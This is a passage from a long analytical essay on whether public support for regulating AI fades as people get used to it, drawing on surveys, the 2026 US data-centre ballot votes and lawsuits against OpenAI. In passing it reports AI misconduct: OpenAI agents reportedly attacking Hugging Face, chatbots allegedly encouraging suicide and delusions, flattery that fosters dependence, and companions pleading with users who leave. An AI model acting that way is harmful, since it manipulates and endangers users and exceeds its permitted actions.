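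This counts against the erosion argument in two ways. First, heavy use can hide an existing wish for reversal, so usage figures don't show that preferences have adapted. Second, the students first encountered these platforms as teenagers or younger. If losing the comparison with life without the platforms were enough to make people want what they have, these students should be among the most contented users, but 57% of those who used Instagram said they would rather live in a world without it.

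However, many people who wish a product didn't exist apparently don't want the government to remove it. In Pew's surveys, only about one in eight TikTok users supported a government ban. The comparison with the campus experiment is imperfect, because Pew surveyed adults of all ages and asked different questions. A government ban, unlike a campus experiment, also raises the issue of free speech, which 74% of the ban's opponents said it would restrict.

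Anyone planning a correction needs to know which of these reasons keeps people using a service, because each calls for a different offer.

| Why she stays | What would show it | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving costs too much | She leaves once someone moves her data for free | Rules that make switching easy |
| Everyone else is there | She refuses to leave alone but votes for everyone to leave | A limit that applies to everybody at once |
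| She wants the service | Neither offer tempts her | Depends on whether the want is adapted or well founded |

Most chatbot use is private, so the trap probably matters less for chatbots than for social media. But it could appear wherever one person's use puts pressure on others. Students may feel they have to write with AI because their classmates do, and someone whose friends all use AI companions may end up using one too.

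### People warm to rules once they apply

The tendency to accept what is in place also helps governments. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies that surveyed people around the start of an expected change: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first presidency. Each time, people presented the change more favourably in the days just after it began than in the days just before. In Ontario, smokers also remembered having smoked less in the places where smoking was now banned.

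A few days are too short for anyone to learn much about a bottle ban. People had known for months that it was coming, and the only news was that it now applied. In Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin describes people as "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better about it", which is close to what Elster's fox does. Because the timing leaves little room for learning, this is some of the cleanest evidence for adapted preferences.

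Surveys taken days apart can't show that the change lasts. Gallup's measure of Trump's approval started at 45% in January 2017 and was below 40% by the end of the year, so any gain from taking office didn't outweigh people's later opinions of him. The change also varies by issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, but the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage moved attitudes less.

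A larger body of evidence concerns resistance to rules. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) combines existing survey data with six preregistered experiments to study reactance, the resentment people feel when someone restricts their freedom. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a seminar abstract on the same work, reports 49,674 people in the surveys and 4,629 in the experiments. According to IFLScience, half the participants in the experiments gave their views on a planned measure, and the other half read that it was already in force.

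People reacted more negatively to planned rules than to rules already in force, whatever their views on the issue itself, such as vaccination. Granulo and colleagues link this to a change in focus. Before a rule starts, people dwell on what they will personally lose, and afterwards they give more weight to the benefits for society. Drawing attention to those benefits beforehand reduced the initial resistance.

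Spain's partial smoking ban of 2006 was an exception to the pattern. It let small bars choose whether to allow smoking, and most did. People may need to experience a rule to get used to it, and Spaniards could still encounter smoke in their usual bar. An AI law with many exemptions might fare as badly. The British Psychological Society also says the research didn't account for people's trust in their government, which could matter a great deal where trust is low.

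The experiments also can't distinguish acceptance from resignation. Someone who reads that a rule already applies may be less angry because protest has become pointless, while still wanting the rule repealed. In the thermostat model, the public's preferred level would then be unchanged, though people would complain less.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In a trial from 3 January to 31 July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to cross the boundary of the inner city. The city then switched the charge off, and residents voted on it in September. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson reports that support rose from about a third of residents shortly before the trial to about 53% of voters in the referendum, and to around two thirds of residents after the charge became permanent in August 2007.

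Some of this was surely learning. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial, and people who had expected chaos could see emptier streets. When the charge stopped, much of the traffic came back. Within a year, voters had lived without the charge, with it and without it again, which is the kind of comparison Elster would want before trusting a preference.

The later rise is harder to explain in the same way, since the main benefit was already visible in 2006. By the time of that rise, the charge was established and people had got used to it. By contrast, several surrounding municipalities held their own votes in 2006, and most went against the charge. Many of their residents drove into the city and would have to pay, and they had not come to accept that after seven months.

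### Service first or rule first

Policies and services both seem to gain from being in place, so it should matter which comes first. The thermostat model, in which the public wants R = P* − P more of a policy, can show this if the preferred level P* drifts towards the actual level P. Let it close a share b of the distance per year:

R after t years = (R at the start) × e^(−bt)

Suppose the system arrives first, as in the earlier clinic example, when rules are at 20 out of 100 and the public prefers 60. If b is 0.2 (an invented figure) and politicians act only when R is at least 25, demand becomes too weak to make them act after two years and four months.

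Now suppose the legislature sets the rules at 60 before any clinic has bought the system, when the public prefers only 45. R is −15, so people think the rules are too strict. After five and a half years, the preferred level has risen to 55, so R is −5. The same tendency that reduced demand for rules in the first case increases support for them here, as long as the legislature keeps them in place through the early years.

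The real drift is probably much less complete, judging by how Americans responded to social spending in the study by Van Hauwaert and colleagues. A rule also has fewer defenders than a service. Uber could spend heavily to remind riders what they stood to lose, but nobody runs ads like that for a speed limit. On balance, a popular service benefits more reliably from being in place than a rule does.

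The order also affects when a company can best resist. If resistance peaks before a rule starts, the best time to campaign is the weeks before the vote, which is when Uber campaigned in New York. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compares Germany with the United States and Sweden. Germany already required commercial drivers to hold a passenger transport licence when Uber arrived. In 2015 a German court banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers before most Germans had used it, so few people lost a service they were used to.

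### Early rules, expiry dates and human alternatives

All this favours making rules early, before many people depend on a service. But early rules for AI will often be wrong, because nobody yet knows the effects of a new technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: a technology is easy to control when it is new, but by the time its effects are clear, it has become hard to change.

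Adaptation makes this problem worse, because it protects wrong rules too. Suppose a country bans AI systems from its clinics that would have found cancers overworked doctors miss. The patients who die never learn that they could have lived, and the survivors regard the waiting list as normal. Their reference point never included the better service, so they don't ask for it. Anyone who uses the erosion argument to call for early restrictions therefore has to accept that the harm of a restriction can also go unnoticed.

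The standard remedy is an expiry date, which makes a law lapse after, say, four years unless a review supports renewing it. New York's freeze on new licences worked roughly this way, with a one-year limit that the city extended. But if people get used to whatever is in place, most will say the rule is fine when asked in a review. A better review would compare the results with measurements and targets that officials had fixed at the start, or with a region that never had the rule. Officials could also suspend the rule for some months, as Stockholm did.

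Legislators could also give the service an expiry date. For example, the clinics' permission to use their AI system could end after five years unless they showed that doctors were still finding illnesses early enough. That puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data, but it only works if somebody is willing to let the permission lapse. The American law on TikTok required its Chinese owner to sell by January 2025 or face a ban. The app was offline for less than a day, and President Trump then put off enforcement several times until the sale a year later. When a third of adults use a service, a deadline is a weak threat unless they have an alternative.

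This is the best reason for keeping human alternatives open. If a few clinics in every region keep their doctors, patients can still compare human care with AI care, and a government that withdraws the AI system has something to expand. Medical schools would also have to keep training enough doctors, since clinics that cannot replace their staff only delay the point at which the AI system can no longer be withdrawn.

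Such alternatives are expensive, and their value depends on how governments fund them. An underfunded clinic with two tired doctors and a leaking roof will convince patients that the AI system is better. If only the wealthy use human doctors, most patients still have nothing to compare the AI system with. The measure works only if ordinary patients use the human clinics occasionally, perhaps for one appointment a year.

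### Why demand for reversal weakens before demand for regulation

A user may support rules on a service long after she has stopped wanting to lose it. Let H be the harm that she feels from the service, and V what it is worth to her, including the trouble of doing without it. She wants it withdrawn if

H > V

Suppose instead that a rule would remove a share r of the harm and a share c of the value. She supports the rule if rH > cV, which is the same as

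H/V > c/r

A rule that removes half the harm and a fifth of the value has c/r = 0.4, so she will support it as long as the harm exceeds two fifths of the value. But she will support withdrawal only while the harm exceeds the whole value.

Adaptation lowers H/V because she feels less of the harm as it becomes normal and depends more on the service. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and halves every four years, she stops supporting withdrawal after about two years and four months and stops supporting the rule after about seven and a half years. For the five years in between, she wants the service fixed but would be angry to lose it. Culpepper and Thelen allow for such users when they write that consumers could welcome rules that don't effectively shut a platform down.

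The order depends on c being smaller than r. A rule that spoils the service more than it reduces the harm can lose support before withdrawal does. For example, a user who has to click through ten warnings before each conversation may decide she would rather have no chatbot at all.

Other people don't follow the pattern either. For people who don't use the service, V is close to zero, so they lose little if it is withdrawn. This fits the wide gap between TikTok's users and non-users in Pew's surveys. For a student in the social media trap, V is high only while her friends stay, so she may support a ban on everyone while refusing to delete her own account. Demand for reversal could therefore last longest where many people have never joined, or where users dislike the service but won't leave unless others do.

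Governments usually want evidence of harm before they act, and gathering it takes years. By then, most users of a popular AI system may accept a rule on how it behaves but not its removal. For many harms, such as companions that plead with people who say goodbye, a rule is enough. But a rule on how the clinics' system behaves will not train the doctors who would have to replace it.

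## What polls and the 2026 US elections show so far

If people come to defend the services they use, demand for rules on AI should fall as use spreads. That hasn't happened in the United States, where people have taken up chatbots quickly since 2022 but have also become more worried about AI and kept asking for more regulation. This counts against any version of the erosion argument in which use makes people content within a year or two. It is much weaker evidence against slower versions, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

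### Worry and use since 2021

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Since 2023 it has also asked whether they have ever used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | not asked |
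| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made AI familiar and newspapers were full of warnings. Over the next two years, use almost doubled and concern hardly moved. This is weak evidence against the idea that use calms people down. But in the model with a moving reference point, the felt gap also levels off, so flat concern doesn't prove that people haven't adapted. Concern would also stay flat if people had made up their minds in 2023 and had no reason to change them.

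A British survey series comes closer to measuring demand for rules than questions about concern do. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies in London, asked people in 2022–23 and again in 2024–25 what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share who named laws and regulation rose from 62% to 72%. Chatbots like ChatGPT had barely reached the public when the first survey began, and by the second roughly four in ten people had used one. Britain passed no general AI law in between, so people weren't reacting to new rules. These are only two surveys, but their results run against the erosion argument.

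PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans have also become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year. The finding comes from the University of Chicago's energy institute and AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

### What Americans wanted in 2026

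Pollsters asked about AI in many different ways in 2026, and the wording matters a good deal here.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 65% answered "too little", 26% "about right" and 8% "too much". The 65% could drop if Congress passed a strong law, as in the thermostat model.

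In the same survey, 67% of respondents had used AI at least a few times in the previous month. Even if every non-user wanted more regulation, nearly half of the users (about 32% of the sample) must have wanted it too.

Views on regulation varied widely with what people expected from AI. Among those who thought its effect on the country would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected an equal mix of good and harm. Even among the 7% who expected a very positive effect, 43% wanted more regulation, though a slim majority were satisfied with the present amount.

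In October AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development instead of rules. According to the news agency AP, 64% of Americans thought it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A science teacher in Utah whom AP interviewed regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests, but she is also angry that the president opposes regulation and worries about what AI does to children. She can want AI development to slow down without giving up the tools she already has, which the question about speed didn't cover.

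CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents thought the country needed it to compete, above all with China, and hoped for medical discoveries. More workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, though they tended to think it would leave fewer jobs overall.

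A 2026 Johns Hopkins University survey found a similar mix of views among people who used AI every day. They liked it far more than others did but still wanted rules.

Few people want AI gone, and a majority want it controlled, which is roughly what we'd expect if demand for reversal weakens before demand for regulation. But the polls show only current opinion, not that Americans once wanted to abolish chatbots and then got used to them, and most probably never wanted to abolish them.

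### Other countries

Most surveys ask whether people favour regulation, and almost everyone says yes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kind they favour. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, asking each to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

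People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the proposals' other two features. The result held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. In China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was high everywhere, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India. China ranked near the top on this question but near the bottom in preferring safety to innovation, which suggests that people in different countries mean different things when they say they want regulation.

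Across the seven countries, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people content with it, although knowing about AI isn't the same as relying on it. Lundgren and Tallberg describe preferences as partly a product of AI development and expect them to change as people experience AI's effects. If so, high support for regulation in 2025 doesn't guarantee high support in 2035.

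Social Europe (2026) reports on an older survey of 24,493 people in 11 wealthy democracies, conducted in 2024 and 2025. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Support for strict regulation of AI that replaces workers was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. This pattern held across political leanings. It is not a sign of adapted preferences, because people were responding to a better deal. But a government could see demand for strict rules fall for good and bad reasons at the same time. Since the survey predates the alarms of 2026, repeating it with the same wording would be a useful check.

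### Young and old

If the erosion argument is right, public demand for correction should fade first among people who have grown up with AI systems and use them most. Polls give conflicting evidence on whether this has happened.

Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May. Overall, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, including 69% of voters under 30 and 84% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was wider on priorities, as 66% of the youngest voters and 88% of the oldest said protecting the public should come before promoting innovation. A sample of that size can't have included many under-30s, so the exact numbers are rough, but gaps of 15 and 22 points are probably too big to be due to chance.

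AP found the reverse in October, when people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. CBS News found in September that views didn't closely follow age. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, support for regulation rose with age.

The polls may be measuring different things. Fox asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to act, while the AP report describes levels of concern among all adults. A 24-year-old can be frightened about her career and have no hope that Washington will act. AP's poll found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. If that is the explanation, young people's worry doesn't become a demand for action because they've given up on the government, not because they've come to like what AI is doing to them.

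Even a consistent age gap wouldn't settle whether younger generations have adapted, because people in every generation may come to see public problems as more urgent as they get older. To show that a generation has adapted, pollsters would have to ask people of the same age the same question in different decades.

### Data centres on the ballot

In 2026 the American public voted on one part of AI, as well as answering polls about it. That part was data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI systems run. In March 2025, 65% of voters supported building data centres across the country and 14% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By December 2025 support and opposition were nearly even, and by April 2026 support had fallen to about 36% and opposition had risen to 53%.

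People liked the idea of a data centre near home even less, but the share opposed depended on how pollsters asked. In March Gallup found 71% of Americans against an AI data centre in their area (48% strongly and 23% somewhat) and 27% in favour, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). In the Annenberg survey, 49% were opposed and 30% said they were neutral. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 57% opposed, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*.

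On 3 November voters in 41 local contests decided on measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the breakdown. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them:

- five complete bans and twelve partial ones
- three six-month pauses, all in Maine
- two sets of zoning rules and two requirements that voters approve large projects
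- two non-binding statements of opposition
- one requirement that developers seeking tax breaks provide financial guarantees

Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The only result against limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to review certain developments, including data centres. Counting earlier votes, the side favouring limits had won 46 of 47 contests in the year up to 13 November, with four more due in December, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

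These towns aren't a representative sample of the country. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures in September, 31 of them put on the ballot by residents' petitions. A town where nobody minds data centres doesn't organise a petition against one, so 40 out of 41 mostly shows that people who were angry enough to force a vote could win it. Still, political feedback worked in those places, within about a year and a half of a time when most Americans said they liked the idea.

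But the conditions were about as favourable to correction as they could be. A data centre arrives all at once, on a particular field, with a named owner, so there is no gradual trend for people to miss. It resembles the frozen lake in the climate experiment more than the slowly changing temperature. Hardly anyone depends on a data centre that doesn't exist yet, so voters weren't asked to give anything up when they blocked new ones. The measures also mostly leave existing data centres alone. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, points out that state law in many cases protects projects with existing approvals, and that data centres already running may earn higher rents because new limits hold back their competitors. Many of the measures apply only above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited time.

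### How much AI counted in the vote

Democrats won the congressional elections on the same day by a landslide, and commentators disagreed about whether AI had anything to do with it.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. Most also thought AI did more harm than good. But Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, placing it last on the list. Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) covers an event where Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described the result.

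Both results can be accurate because the questions differ. A voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. When CBS's exit poll asked voters to choose the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). In a poll of 3,000 midterm voters by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, inflation and the cost of living motivated voters most, and healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered (Xu, Tang and Smedley, *The Receipts*, 2026). The report doesn't list AI among the main motives. In the same poll, voters took the progressive side on AI by double digits (Navigator Research, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026).

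AI itself had low salience, but the 1% probably understates its effect, because AI could also influence voters through their bills. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, linking them to tax breaks, higher electricity prices and politicians who took the industry's money. Someone who saw these advertisements and voted on the cost of living would count as an economy voter in every poll.

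Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, and people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can act on that demand with little political risk, but ignoring it may also carry little risk if nobody's vote depends on it.

Newsweek made more of the result than the evidence allows. It scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of writing were boosters. But Republicans in general scored as friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and it was a terrible year for Republicans. To show that boosting AI made them lose, we'd need to know how many winning Republicans were boosters too.

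TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. Some people may still have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted their candidate's view of data centres.

Politicians seem to have been convinced anyway. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line stances on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

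### What the opponents object to

A defender of the erosion argument can accept all of this and say that people oppose AI's effects on power bills, land and jobs, but not the AI services they use. On that reading, voters in these elections were objecting to the buildings and not to their chatbots.

In a poll reported in TPM, people explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. The environment came up most, mentioned by 28% of respondents, followed by quality of life at 15%. Distrust of AI or the AI industry came up in 13% of responses, and utility costs in 10%. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) analysed a different poll and found that people's support for a nearby data centre depended most on whether they thought it would make their community a better place to live. Neither question is about AI services.

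When Buchanan told his focus groups that data centres help to run services like satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants answered that those seemed to be working fine already and asked why more data centres were needed. They liked the services, had no plan to give them up and saw no connection between keeping them and accepting a data centre. This is another example of people defending what they have against anything new, whether or not they're right about the engineering.

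Change Research's wording test is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the pollster described data centres to some voters as powering technologies such as AI, and to others only as places that store and process data. Support was 35% with AI in the question and 37% without it. Voters may dislike the buildings whatever runs inside them, or they may already have known what data centres were for, so that they learned nothing new from the mention of AI.

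Other evidence suggests that dislike of AI does feed the opposition. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to having one. Gallup found far more opposition to a local AI data centre than to a local nuclear power plant, which would be surprising if people objected only to noise and ugly buildings. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the event Mills covered that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the facilities. At the same event Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he heard felt that the world was moving faster and that they had less control over it, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

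The ballot measures were about land and electricity, so they don't show that people would correct a harm from a service they enjoy. But public concern about AI seems to go beyond those issues, since majorities also want AI kept under human control and regulated more than it is. Hardly any polls have tested whether people want rules for a particular popular service. A poll asking daily users of AI companions whether companies should be allowed to have the companions plead with people who say goodbye would be more informative than another one on whether AI needs regulation.

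The distinction also matters less if data centre limits slow down AI as a whole. If enough places refuse to host data centres, companies will have less computing power for everything, including the services people would never vote against. This correction would be crude, and companies may build in the next county instead, but it would come from people whose preferences have not adapted.

### Why comparing users with non-users doesn't settle it

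A survey might find that daily AI users want fewer rules than other people do. Using AI may have changed their minds, or people who already liked AI may have been the first to use it. A cross-sectional survey, which interviews each person once, can't distinguish adaptation from self-selection.

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 20 use a chatbot every day. Sixty percent of these users want stricter rules, as do 80% of the other adults. A few years later, the town has 60 daily users. The table shows what a second survey would find if nothing else had changed.

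| | Users who want stricter rules | Non-users who want them | Whole town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start, with 20 users | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| Later, with 60 users, if use changes people's minds | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Later, with 60 users, if it doesn't | 73% | 80% | 76% |

In the last row, the 40 new users keep their old opinions, so the opinions of users as a group move closer to everyone else's. The first survey alone fits both explanations equally well. Adding the second helps distinguish them, but only if the new users are typical of the people who hadn't joined. If the most enthusiastic remaining non-users join next, the gap between users and non-users stays wide even though nobody has changed their mind.

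The town-wide total is also a poor guide to how use changes people's views. Even when the number of users tripled and use changed everyone who took it up, support for stricter rules fell by only eight points. One alarming summer could hide a drop that small. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace, so the public was unusually nervous when AP polled it in October. If worry about AI works like the one-off scandal in the model, it will fade over the following year whether or not anyone fixes the problem. The October 2027 poll will be more informative than the October 2026 one because this alarm may have faded by then.

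### Could anything count against the argument?

A critic may object that no evidence could refute the erosion argument if both protest and calm count as support for it. Its defenders say that people who protest against AI haven't adapted yet or are angry about something else, and that people who are calm have adapted.

The critic is right about anyone who argues like that, and the previous pages came close to doing so when discussing the flat line in Pew's series. A claim about adaptation can be tested if it specifies beforehand which service, which people and how fast. If people adapt at a rate of 0.2 a year, as in the worked example, someone who started using a chatbot daily in early 2023 should by now be about halfway to treating it as normal. At the slowest rate that fits the German surveys, she would be only a fifth of the way. The faster rate therefore implies that early users' views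 should already have softened visibly, and the fact that so many users still want more regulation is some evidence against it. The slower rate is still consistent with these results, but it would not be if no softening ever appeared.

Public calm has to be checked against outcomes, because people also stop complaining when a problem has gone away. If the clinics' patients are calm while late diagnoses keep rising, the erosion argument has some support, but not if doctors are finding illnesses as early as they used to.

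Several observations would count against the argument. Some of them are within reach.

| Observation | What it would show | What exists by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same people use a service more over several years and want rules on it as much as before | Use doesn't reduce demand for regulation | Trials of up to a month, which asked about liking and attachment. Pew re-interviews people from a standing panel but its published series compares totals |
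| As a service spreads, users and non-users come to agree about rules | The early users were different from the start | Single surveys, such as the one from Johns Hopkins |
| Places that got an AI service early complain about it as much as places that got it late | Time with a service doesn't dull complaints | Clinics and schools adopt AI at different times, so researchers could collect this |
| People who lose a service for some months vote against getting it back | Habit doesn't protect a service | The campus experiments on social media come near. When GPT-4o went, its users had a similar model to move to |
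| People who grew up with a service wish it away as often as their elders do | Losing the comparison doesn't create the want | Many students would rather live without Instagram. For AI the age patterns conflict |

A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would be the most valuable of these. If Pew linked its members' answers on ChatGPT to their answers on regulation a few years apart, it could compare people whose use grew with people whose use didn't, and a frightening news story would affect both groups. If support for rules held steady among people whose use grew, that would be strong evidence against the erosion argument. If it fell among them but held steady among the others, that would be the first good evidence that the argument describes AI. But people whose use grew may have changed in other ways too, such as getting a new job that requires AI.

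An experiment would avoid that problem. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots for three weeks. The design would also allow a year-long study with a few added questions about what the government should allow.

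## Who would still object

An experiment like that would measure people's average response. Even if most chatbot users stopped wanting rules, some people would still object, because the processes that change what people want don't reach everyone. Someone who never uses a service can't form a habit of it. A mother who blames a chatbot for her son's death won't come to see the loss as normal. Older people can still compare the present with what came before, and engineers with access to a company's records can see harm that no user notices. These groups make up the dissenting minority, and they differ greatly in size, in what they know and in how long they are likely to keep objecting.

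### People who don't use the systems

In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, about a third of Americans had rarely or never used AI in the previous month. They have little to lose if AI is regulated or withdrawn. Non-users of TikTok, who were in a similar position, were far more willing than its users to support a ban. People who don't use AI can see harm from outside, such as when a friend with an AI companion stops calling, but they can't see what goes on in the conversations, so users can easily dismiss their objections as ignorance.

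The number of adults who have never tried ChatGPT is shrinking, and they would be a minority by 2028 if its use kept growing as fast as it did in Pew's surveys. Many of them have no use for a chatbot yet rather than an objection to it, and will probably start using one when it appears in a program they already have.

People who deliberately refuse to use AI will probably keep objecting for longer, but only where they can refuse. A patient can decline to talk to a chatbot at home, but if every clinic in the region uses the AI system, she becomes a user even if she objects.

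### People who bear the costs

Workers who lose their jobs to AI are unlikely to get used to it completely. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life and then partly recovered, but on average didn't return to their earlier level even after finding new work. This means that c, the share of a harm that people eventually stop counting in the model with a moving reference point, is below 1 for unemployment.

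Threatened workers can also organise. In July 2024 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA called video-game performers out on strike, largely because companies could use AI to copy their voices and movements. Their contract covered more than 2,500 performers, and the strike lasted nearly eleven months. In July 2025 about 95% of the members who voted approved a new contract that requires companies to get a performer's consent before using a digital copy. The performers were demanding regulation of AI and didn't ask studios to give it up.

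They could strike because they still had work to withhold. Workers who have lost their jobs take other ones, move away or retire, and lose touch with each other. Slow job losses may produce even fewer objectors, because a company can shrink its staff by not replacing those who leave. A 23-year-old whom nobody hires as a medical secretary in 2030 may never learn that there would once have been a job for her. She may be angry about her prospects without connecting them to the clinics' AI system.

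People who live near planned data centres are also burdened without much benefit, and they won nearly all of their ballot contests in 2026. They object to building in a particular place, and may stop objecting once the company builds somewhere else.

### People who remember

Older people knew the world before AI systems, so they have a basis for comparison that the young lack. But the Fox News and AP polls gave conflicting results on whether older people care more about AI than the young do.

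If adults' ages are spread evenly between 18 and 88, the share of adults who were at least 18 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would fall by about 1.4 percentage points a year. They would still make up 71% of adults after 20 years, and half after 35 years, in 2057. A failure that took thirty years would therefore reach its point of no return while most voters could still remember life without chatbots.

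However, people who remember the past don't necessarily judge the present by it. Moore and colleagues found that people seem to compare the weather with that of the past few years, although most could presumably remember earlier summers. A 70-year-old may remember that doctors used to spend twenty minutes with her and still judge this year's visit against last year's, unless someone asks her about the earlier visits.

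Knowledge would fade sooner among professionals than among voters. If doctors work from 26 to 65 and their ages are spread evenly, half of those practising in 2022 will have retired by about 2042, about fifteen years before half of 2022's voters have left the electorate. These doctors are also the people who could say which illnesses the clinics used to catch.

### Families who sue

On 6 November 2025, lawyers from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Some were on behalf of families of people who had died by suicide, and others on behalf of people who said the chatbot had caused their delusions. All seven concern GPT-4o, the model whose removal had prompted other users to protest three months earlier.

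A California court later grouped twelve ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) covers eight of them. Five are for wrongful death, and the people who died were 16 to 48 years old. More suits followed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Seven families sued in April, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports thirty more complaints in September from people who were at the shooting, including students and teachers. On 13 and 14 October, plaintiffs filed thirteen more complaints against OpenAI, eight of them from state attorneys general, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

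Many of these families know their own cases in unusual detail because they have read the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The families' allegations remain unproven. In an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

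Even these plaintiffs mostly want AI regulated rather than rolled back. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes the father saying that "AI is beneficial to humanity" and will help cure cancer. His family wants limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety. *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge families want a court to make OpenAI alert the police to credible threats and accept independent monitoring.

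Unlike a death, most losses in a slow AI failure can't be tied to a particular person or date. Nobody can sue over slightly shorter visits to the doctor. The attorneys general come closer to addressing slow harm, since their complaints include damage to critical thinking and the use of flattery to make users dependent, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A state can bring such a claim without identifying anyone whose life the product ruined.

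The families may drop out of the public argument even though their grief will last. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot maker Character Technologies agreed to settle suits from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) says the court documents didn't disclose the terms. A settlement can be the right choice for a family, but it usually means there will be no trial that could make internal documents public.

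### Communities that decide before they adopt

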